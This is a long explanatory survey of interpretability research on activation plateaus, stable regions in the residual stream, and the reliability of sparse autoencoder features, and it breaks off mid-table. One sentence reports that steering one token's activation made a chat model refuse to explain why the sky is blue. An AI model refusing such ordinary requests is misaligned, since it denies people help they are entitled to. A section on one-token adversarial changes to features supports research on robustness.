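Most language models are transformers, in which every token has its own vector. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the update as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector that layer i receives and cᵢ is what the layer adds. Part of cᵢ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from an MLP, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An early change to the vector therefore stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it, and they may also amplify it.

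Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how such a change develops:

- They ran a model on two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's vector after the first layer, which gave A for the first prompt and B for the second.
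- They ran the first prompt again, but replaced A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1.
- For each α, they measured d(α), the straight-line distance between the last layer's vector in this run and in the ordinary run.

They then plotted d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. An invented example shows the two shapes this curve can take. Its last column follows the formula 1/(1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))).

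| α | Proportional response | Response with plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The steepest slope is 1 in the proportional column and 5 in the other. Plateaus also affect the ratio R. Suppose a concept-changing edit moves the activation 0.6 of the way along this line and a matched control moves it 0.4 of the way. After the first layer, R is 1.5. At the output, R is still 1.5 if the response is proportional, but about 7 (0.88/0.12) with plateaus. If the edits moved the activation only 0.3 and 0.2 of the way, then with plateaus neither would shift the output by more than 2% of the full distance, and a researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the model did not detect the change.

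In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, three pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues considered dissimilar, including the pair ending in "very" and "in", gave curves with plateaus. Three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains *stable regions*, within which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions while similar ones probably share a region.

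The straight lines are weaker evidence than the jumps, because a model without any stable regions would also produce them. Dividing by d(1) also removes the total distance the output moved, which should be small when both prompts are in the same stable region.

### How the regions develop

To see how these regions depend on training and model size, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves. The curves became steeper during training, but levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in the larger OLMo-7B. In both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, larger fully trained models had steeper curves.

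A steeper average curve could mean that the model has more regions or that existing boundaries have sharpened. To look at the regions directly, the researchers took flat slices through the space after OLMo-7B's first layer, each passing through three real activations, and coloured every point by which of the three produced the most similar output. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. By 2,750 billion tokens, the slices contained solid patches with sharp edges, and in a few, one region appeared to have split into two.

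The regions also seem much larger than polytopes, the cells into which earlier researchers divided networks' activation spaces. On a path between two dissimilar prompts, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer switched sign.

The experiment replaced only the last token's vector. At α = 1, that vector is B, but the model still attends to the first prompt's earlier tokens. The path therefore ends at the second prompt's ordinary output when the prompts differ only in the last word, but not when they are unrelated.

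Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using a different kind of path through activation space.

### Why researchers rotate the activation

A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones. If the vectors are at right angles, the midpoint is only 71% as long as either end. This matters because a layer's contribution has a larger relative effect on a shorter vector. For vectors at right angles, the direction also changes twice as fast in the middle of the line as at the ends. A model that responded in proportion to the angle would therefore produce a slightly S-shaped curve, with a steepest slope of about 1.3.

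Rotating the activation avoids this. If a is the original activation and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

a(θ) = a cos θ + ‖a‖ u sin θ

which has the same length as a at every angle θ. Janiak and colleagues used straight lines, but their untrained models gave nearly straight curves with the same method, so this geometry probably does not account for the jumps.

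Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already used both kinds of path on GPT-2 small. They were testing a prediction from the theory of *superposition*, which holds that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active concept adds a little noise along the directions of others. The network should therefore be able to suppress small amounts of noise, an ability the researchers call error correction.

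They rotated activations from ten-token texts in random directions and found that the next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. The *activation plateau* was therefore specific to activations produced by real text, though Heimersheim warned that the explanation might be trivial, since a model may behave oddly on vectors it never encounters.

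### Where in the network plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the cause of plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They again used prompts that differed only in the last token. Some pairs of prompts produced plateaus, while others produced nearly straight curves. When plateaus appeared, each further layer made them flatter and the jump between them sharper, so their sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between the altered activation and the measurement.

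They then fixed the output of either the attention or the MLPs at its average over the whole path. Fixing attention had little effect, while fixing the MLPs removed the plateaus. A version of the model without the usual rescaling of vectors before each layer gave almost the same curves, so plateaus do not require that step.

Patrawala and colleagues describe another kind of correction, which occurs during ordinary processing. In five of seven families of models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. This pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and visible after 21%. But GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern and still have plateaus, so it cannot be the general cause of plateaus.

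### Do some directions matter more than others?

Error correction should suppress noise but not concepts. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore expected *sensitive directions*, along which a smaller shift is enough to change the output. In GPT-2 small, moving an activation towards another real activation did change the output after a smaller shift than moving it towards a random one.

Later work weakened this result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) noticed that moving from one activation towards another also subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. They instead used differences between two other activations as directions, so that the original was not subtracted. Over about two million tokens, differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same covariance.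 Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in it.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns and that people can often read as concepts. When they moved a real activation towards a carefully built artificial one, the model's output changed most steeply after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for a real target and 52 for a random one. When they started from the artificial activation instead, the plateau, the region where the output barely changes, was weaker than around a real activation. The artificial activation had the same number of active features as a real one, with the same strengths and similar angles to the strongest feature, but the features themselves were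 different, so matching these properties was not enough to reproduce a real activation's stability.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, June 2026) compares a shift along one meaningful direction with a shift along a mixture of two, such as gender and wealth. This is a better comparison than one between a meaningful direction and a random one. If the model reacts only to the overall size of a shift, splitting it between two concepts should make no difference. If the model corrects errors along each concept separately, the split shift should need to be larger to have the same effect, because it is weaker along each concept.

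Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They obtained the gender direction by averaging the differences between activations for pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and did the same for 32 other distinctions, including sentiment, tense, natural languages and programming languages. They then rotated the layer-2 activations of 30 unrelated five-token texts and measured the response at layer 40. The plateau "broke" at the angle where the median response passed half the smaller of the two maximum responses for the directions alone. For a mixture, they fitted

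(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

Here s is the sine of the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau, s₁ and s₂ are the values for each direction alone, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture has

s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

When p is 2, this equals 1 and the mixture works as well as either direction alone. When p is higher, the mixture needs a larger shift. The last column shows the result of this formula for the average p of each type of direction.

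| Type of direction | Average p (95% confidence interval) | Extra shift for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| From matched prompts, such as "He" and "She" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Chosen by an algorithm for their large effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Largest variation among activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
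| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The fourth row is the strictest control, because its directions also come from differences between real activations but have no shared meaning. When the researchers gradually turned the meaningful directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and when the researchers altered layer 5, 10 or 20 instead of layer 2.

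The preference for meaningful directions is therefore consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that it would be larger if they knew the model's true directions. In a toy network where they knew these, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular value of p. A high p is also not enough to identify a concept, because in preliminary searches for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts. They also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness acquired in training rather than error correction.

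### Natural and synthetic activations

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues revisited the comparison between real and artificial starting points in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with three kinds of synthetic activation. The first matched real activations only in length. The second was made by shuffling the values of each coordinate among real activations, and the third was drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

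One of their measures was how much a layer lengthens the vector. Real activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. In the layers where this difference was clearest, it separated real activations from the bell-shaped synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. At the last layer measured, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.74.

The second measure is how quickly the output of a block of several layers changes as one activation is rotated toward another. This rate typically peaked between two real activations, as it does at the boundary between stable regions, but usually did not peak between two synthetic ones. On 128 new pairs of real activations, the height of the peak distinguished them from synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984. Matching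 the mean and covariance is therefore not enough to reproduce the boundaries, which suggests that the model has learned them around the particular activations that text produces.

The evidence that later layers repair synthetic activations is less direct. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. But two vectors can grow at the same rate without representing similar things, so this does not show that the model has recovered a sensible meaning.

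Changing activations directly gives better evidence that the boundaries affect behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues shifted activations from English text in a direction that makes Llama continue in Chinese. They found separate regions for the two languages and chose the size of each shift so that it ended at the most stable point of the Chinese region. On web text, the most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best shift of a fixed size. In a chat version of Llama, moving a single token's activation into a region associated with refusals made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

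### Meaning or the next word?

Languages and refusals are very broad categories, and it is much less clear whether regions also separate near-identical prompts with different meanings, because meaning and the next word usually change together. In the dissimilar pairs that Janiak and colleagues chose, the predictions differ too. Qwen2 predicts "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". In another pair, the predictions are "mom" after "call her" and a full stop after "call him". Those prompts differ in grammar as well as gender, since "her" can introduce a noun and "him" cannot. By contrast, "mist" and "dust" are different substances, but much the same words could follow them, and the curve for that pair was nearly straight.

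These few examples fit the idea that regions correspond to the next word at least as well as the idea that they correspond to meaning. The method favours the first result because it measures the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In addition, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that the first layer already turns activations sharply away from the current token and towards predictions of the next, so the starting points A and B also partly reflect what comes next.

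A fairer test would vary meaning and the next word separately, as in these invented pairs:

| Pair | Meaning | Likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| "She is fond" / "She is keen" | Nearly the same | Different ("of" / "on") |
| "She lives in France" / "She lives in Spain" | Different | Much the same |

Only the first pair should show a jump if regions follow the next word, and only the second if they follow meaning. A straight curve for France and Spain would not prove that the model had merged them, because the model can still use the difference in the middle layers when it processes later tokens. To test this, a researcher could add "The capital of that country is" to both prompts, alter the activation of the country's name as before, and check whether the answer jumps from Paris to Madrid.

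Larger models may have finer boundaries. Janiak and colleagues found less contrast between their similar and dissimilar pairs in bigger Qwen2 models, and suggested that these models predict more precisely even when prompts are alike. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated behavior for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts. A test of specificity depends on this case, which they leave for future work.

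A path between two inputs can also cross more than two regions. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gradually reduced the weight of the four repetitions of "apple" in a question about how many fruits a sentence mentions. Llama 3's top answer went from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, with gradual transitions between them. A curve that records only the distance from the starting output could make several changes in the answer look like one smooth change.

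### From altered activations to altered inputs

Most points on these paths do not correspond to any text. Changing the last word of a prompt moves the activation from A to B in one step, without passing through intermediate points such as α = 0.3. A plateau matters for input changes only if some edits shift the activation little enough to keep it within the plateau.

The position of the edit also matters. Replacing the last word changes the vector at that position from the start. Inserting "not" near the beginning of a sentence leaves the last word the same, so its vector after the first layer may change only slightly. The effect of "not" then reaches the last position through attention in later layers, and an experiment on the last token's early vector does not reproduce this process.

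A misspelt word often breaks into different tokens, which may move the activations well outside the plateau even though a reader hardly notices the error. This may help to explain how a model can have wide plateaus and still be as brittle as Haller and colleagues found when they added typing errors to true and false statements.

The directions taken from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" come closest to real edits, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged each direction over at least 30 pairs and then applied it to unrelated texts at angles they chose. To connect the two kinds of test, a researcher could measure the angle that each real edit produces at layer 2 and compare it with the angle at which the plateau breaks in that direction. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) provides some of what this requires, since it measures how typing errors, replaced words and shuffled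 tokens change both representations and output in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The comparison would also need matched controls, because a synonym that breaks the plateau as easily as an antonym would show that the boundary does not follow the concept.

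## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had to decide in advance which distinctions to test, such as gender or tense. A sparse autoencoder can be used without such a list, because it learns its *features* while being trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few of them. Separate features for commas and full stops would be imperfect evidence of how finely the model divides punctuation, because the autoencoder's training also makes some divisions more likely than others. Its features may therefore be finer or coarser than the model's distinctions.

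### From activations to labelled features

Researchers record a model's activations at one layer over a large body of text, then train the autoencoder to reproduce them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number for each feature. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and in some designs it also sets all but the largest numbers to zero, so most features are off. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's number, then adds up the results and the constant vector b_dec. The number of features is the *dictionary size*. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries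 of 768 to 98,304 features.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, weighted by λ. The penalty is often the sum of the numbers in f. Without it, the autoencoder could combine hundreds of features for every activation, and none of them would have to correspond to a concept. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening the directions. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, k, on the number of active features.

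Features have no labels after training, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses this description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the interpretability score measures how well it predicts.

### Does a feature respond to similar texts?

A feature labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests, and the passages that activate it do not show which ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore measured *feature sensitivity*, the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it. Despite the similar name, high feature sensitivity is almost the reverse of over-sensitivity, because it means that the feature still activates when the wording changes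 but the concept does not.

For each feature, they searched two million tokens of text and cut out 15 short passages around tokens that activated it. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. If the passages mention watermelons, for instance, a new text might list the ingredients of a watermelon sorbet. The request contained no description of the feature, because a wrong description would lead to unsuitable texts and make a good feature look unreliable. The score is

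feature sensitivity = (generated texts that activate the feature) / (all generated texts)

A low score could mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with real examples of a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. The samples are small and one of the researchers helped with the rating, but poor imitation does not seem to explain most of the failures.

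Most features scored well, but a clear label does not guarantee that a feature responds reliably to what the label describes. In a dictionary of about a million features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the rate of failures roughly doubled. Among smaller dictionaries for two models, sensitivity also fell as size increased in all seven types of autoencoder. At a given size, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with more features active at once. Tian and colleagues kept only features that were common enough to yield 15 passages and that still responded to at least 90% of the shortened passages. This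 excluded 51% of the features they sampled from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the million-feature ones, and the excluded features may follow a different pattern.

A feature may have low sensitivity because it responds to an arbitrary part of a concept, or because it responds to a narrower concept that people did not notice in the examples. Suppose a feature is active only where watermelon is an ingredient, but the annotators think its examples are about watermelons in general. They would accept a text about growing watermelons as a good match, and the feature's inactivity on that text would count as a failure, even though it distinguishes more finely than they did.

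The measure also covers only one of the two errors in a perturbation test, since a feature active on every text would score 1. A researcher could test how specific a feature is by replacing "watermelon" with "cantaloupe" in the same ten texts and counting how often the feature turns off.

### Changing one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues looked for the small changes that disturb features most. They allowed an algorithm to replace one token of a text or add one at the end. Its four settings combined two kinds of goal with two ways of measuring success:

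| Goal | All active features together | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original | Make the set of active features as different as possible | Turn the feature on or off |
| Move towards an unrelated text | Make the set resemble that of the unrelated text | Turn the feature on or off to match the unrelated text |

To compare whole sets, they took the k most active features for each text and calculated

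overlap = (number of features in both sets) / k

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one token could reduce the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%, or nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. In most tests of single features, the algorithm switched more than 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when the goal was to turn them off. It consistently failed to turn on the features that had been least active for the original text, probably because many of them never activate.

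The model itself still seemed to represent the general subject of the text. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. Across three models and four sets of texts, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the changes. The researchers also asked the models what the texts were about and read the answers, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the new token. These checks are much coarser than the feature measurements. A headline can stay about business even if one changed word gives it a different meaning, so the experiment does not show that every change in the features was a mistake.

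Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and dictionary. None of the individual features chosen for this test switched on or off. These were the most and least active features for each text, so the synonyms must mainly have affected features in between, some of which may have been barely active. The overlap counts a feature just above zero as much as the strongest one. Several weak features can also cross zero while the activation stays within its plateau.

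The experiment lacks the comparison that proved decisive for sentence embeddings. Li and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens is a fair guide to how much the meaning has changed, although one word is enough to reverse an instruction. A researcher could replace the same word with an antonym and compute

R = (1 − overlap after the antonym) / (1 − overlap after the synonym)

If swapping a word for a synonym replaces 30% of the active features and swapping it for an antonym replaces 60%, R is 2, and the features respond to meaning despite being unstable. If the antonym also replaces 30%, R is 1, and the features respond to the change of word but give little information about the change of concept.

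### Splitting and absorption

Features can also divide a concept in unexpected places. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes *feature splitting*, where, for example, a punctuation feature in a small dictionary can become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one. No single feature then responds to all punctuation.

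In *feature absorption*, the general feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the examples it should cover. A "maths" feature may not respond to algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does. Bussmann and colleagues found a case in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words and names, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

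*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both in terms of sets. If P is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature, and P₁ to Pᵣ are those that activate the narrower ones, then splitting means

P ≈ P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pᵣ, with almost no overlap between the narrower sets

Absorption means that some inputs belong to a narrower concept, and therefore to the broader one, but don't activate the broader concept's feature. If this happened with algebra, replacing a geometry problem with an algebra problem would turn off the "maths" feature, even though both are maths.

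The sparsity penalty encourages both. As a simplified example, let m be a direction for maths and a a direction for algebra, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Suppose that the model's activation is m for most maths texts and m + a for algebra. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both for algebra, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Alternatively, the "algebra" feature can point along m + a. That vector has length √2, so this one feature reconstructs it perfectly with a penalty of 1.41, provided that the "maths" feature stays off. For 100 maths texts, 20 of them about algebra, the totals are:

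| Dictionary | 80 other maths texts | 20 algebra texts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maths" active on all maths | 80 × 1 | 20 × 2 | 120 |
| "Maths" silent on algebra | 80 × 1 | 20 × 1.41 | 108.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so training favours the sparser one, which has the gap. The difference in sparsity would be larger still if every text were about either algebra or geometry. Two features, along m + a and m + g, would then replace three, where g is a direction for geometry at right angles to m and a. The dictionary would have no general "maths" feature, even though the model's activations always contained m.

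This also shows why the features can change completely when the representation moves very little. Suppose the parts specific to each subject are much weaker, so that the activations are m + 0.2a and m + 0.2g. Their cosine similarity is 1/1.04, or 0.96. The sparsity penalty per text is 1.02λ with one feature for each subject, and 1.2λ with a shared "maths" feature plus a specific one. If λ is small and the dictionary is large enough, training will still favour two separate features. Changing the text from algebra to geometry then turns one off and the other on, so the two texts share no active features, while a perturbation test on the model's own activations would show almost no change.

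### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary might only divide a smaller one's features more finely, or it might also find concepts that the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method called *stitching*, in which they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell when a feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when it duplicated existing features, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

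The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature. In GPT-2 small, a feature usually lowered the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary, and otherwise usually raised it. According to Bussmann and colleagues' summary of these results, about a third of the larger dictionary's features were new when a dictionary doubled in size. The rest represented much the same information as before, but with fewer features active at once.

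Some of the duplicates resembled several old features rather than a part of one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only the "blue square" feature is active. They found a similar pattern when they trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of existing features. It represented a feature for "Einstein" as a combination of features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

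Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. The number of features a concept receives is therefore a poor measure of a model's specificity. The same model can appear to have one punctuation concept or three, depending on the dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep broad and narrow features together. Their *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, arranges its features in a fixed order. The first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If M is the list of group sizes, the reconstruction part of the loss is

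Σ over m in M of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

This removes the advantage of absorption in the maths example. Suppose the smallest group contains only the "maths" feature. If that feature is inactive on an algebra text, the group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is ‖m + a‖² = 2. If the feature is active, the error is ‖a‖² = 1. With λ at 0.1, turning the feature off lowers the penalty by about 0.06 but raises the error by 1, so the feature should stay active.

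The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with known features, where narrow features could occur only together with broader ones. An ordinary autoencoder turned the broad features off when the narrow ones appeared, whereas the Matryoshka version kept them on. In Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka version also showed much less absorption, though its reconstruction was slightly worse. *C²R* (2026) tries a different remedy, adding a penalty when several features jointly represent one concept.

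Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption, but their features are still not fully reliable. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also declined in larger Matryoshka dictionaries. The artificial data contained a hierarchy for the autoencoder to recover, but nobody knows the true features of Gemma. A design that favours broad features may therefore recover concepts the model has, or it may group together things the model represents separately.

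### Two theories of splitting

The calculation for maths and algebra uses directions chosen for convenience, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a similar result for directions at any angle. In an optimal dictionary with the usual penalty, no feature is active only when another feature is active. A "labrador" feature inside a "dog" feature breaks this rule, because every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can satisfy the rule by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by keeping a "dog" feature that is inactive on labradors. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the remaining broad feature means "none of the others".

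More room in the dictionary allows more splitting. Suppose that two features contribute vectors u and v to the reconstruction of one activation. A single feature along their sum would cost no more, since

‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖

and it costs less unless u and v point the same way. With unlimited room, the cheapest dictionary can therefore give every activation its own feature, except that activations along the same line from a common starting point can share one. No model needs to distinguish its inputs so finely for this to happen.

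Dorrell tested the rule on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like its training data. But there were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, often because one feature was active in those texts only where a broader one was. Violations can therefore warn that a dictionary does not suit the text under study. However, the rule describes ideal solutions, which the encoders in real autoencoders may not reach.

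In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more optimistic account. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic, or atomic, features. They prove that under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Features in a small dictionary should then often persist in all larger ones, and a broad feature that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

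Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. As predicted, a feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then improved again. In the largest dictionary for one model, they found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower feature, such as "Music" and "Jazz".

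The two theories are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different training rules. Dorrell studied a penalty on the total activity of the features. Peng and colleagues used a design that allows k active features and does not penalise their activity. In the maths example, k = 1 would force the dictionary to combine maths and algebra, while k = 2 would let both features respond without an added penalty. The results from Peng and colleagues are consistent with this. They had increased k with dictionary size, from 32 up to 128, and the temporary loss of the "a" feature disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest. The return of the broad feature may therefore be due more to k than to dictionary size.

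### Does the fineness belong to the model?

The persistent features are the best evidence so far that dictionaries find something stable, but stability alone does not show that the model uses these divisions. Several dictionaries could learn the same features because their training text contains the same patterns. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this by training dictionaries on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features still matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (the directions of greatest variation in the activations).

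Other results suggest that the autoencoder itself affects which features are found. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned different features. The model was the same each time, so it cannot have caused those differences. Bussmann and colleagues' tests on artificial data show that an ordinary autoencoder can lose a broad feature that is known to exist.

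A feature can have a convincing label even when training has hardly changed its direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept some of an autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Another study tested whether edits to features could control a known computation in the model, and an autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Tests that intervene in the model are therefore more informative here than labels.

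The existing measure of absorption uses the model's activations as a reference. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the method, which Chanin and colleagues developed for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe to find the direction that represents an initial letter, such as "s", then selected the features that best detect the same letter. If the probe detects the "s" in "short" but those features do not, the dictionary has failed to capture information that the model's activations contain. To measure splitting, they checked whether adding another feature raised the F1 score for detecting the letter by more than 0.03.

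The same approach could show whether separate features for commas and question marks reflect a division in the model. A researcher could find a direction that distinguishes commas from ordinary words, without using any other punctuation, and test whether it also picks out question marks. If it does, the model represents something common to both, which the dictionary has hidden by splitting it into separate features. If it does not, the model may represent them separately, or the direction may be too specific to commas because it was learned from commas alone.

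To find out whether the model uses the common part, the researcher could then remove it from the activations and compare what happens to the output after each punctuation mark. The comparison needs care. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on the activations, a standard measure of how similarly two features affect it is a product:

causal similarity = (similarity of when they are active) × (similarity of their directions' effects)

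A "comma" feature and a "question mark" feature are never active on the same token, so the first factor and the product are both 0, even if the two directions affect the output in the same way. To compare the effects alone, a researcher has to shift the same activations along each direction in turn. If both shifts change the output in the same way, the model treats the two marks alike in this respect, even though the dictionary has separate features for them. If the effects differ much more than those of two "comma" features from separately trained dictionaries, the distinction probably comes from the model rather than the dictionary. Researchers could then use crosscoders, which are autoencoders that can cover several checkpoints at once, to find when the distinction arose in training.

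## How broad categories divide into finer ones during training

A model that ends up with separate representations for commas and question marks may first have learned only that both are punctuation. Children seem to learn in a similar order, distinguishing animals from plants before birds from fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that a very simple network must learn broad categories before finer ones when its data form a hierarchy, and calculated how long each step takes (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, 2018).

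### Stronger patterns first

Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties. It has one layer between input and output and uses no non-linear function, so it simply multiplies the input x by two matrices of weights:

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

A small invented example, similar to theirs, has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
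| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

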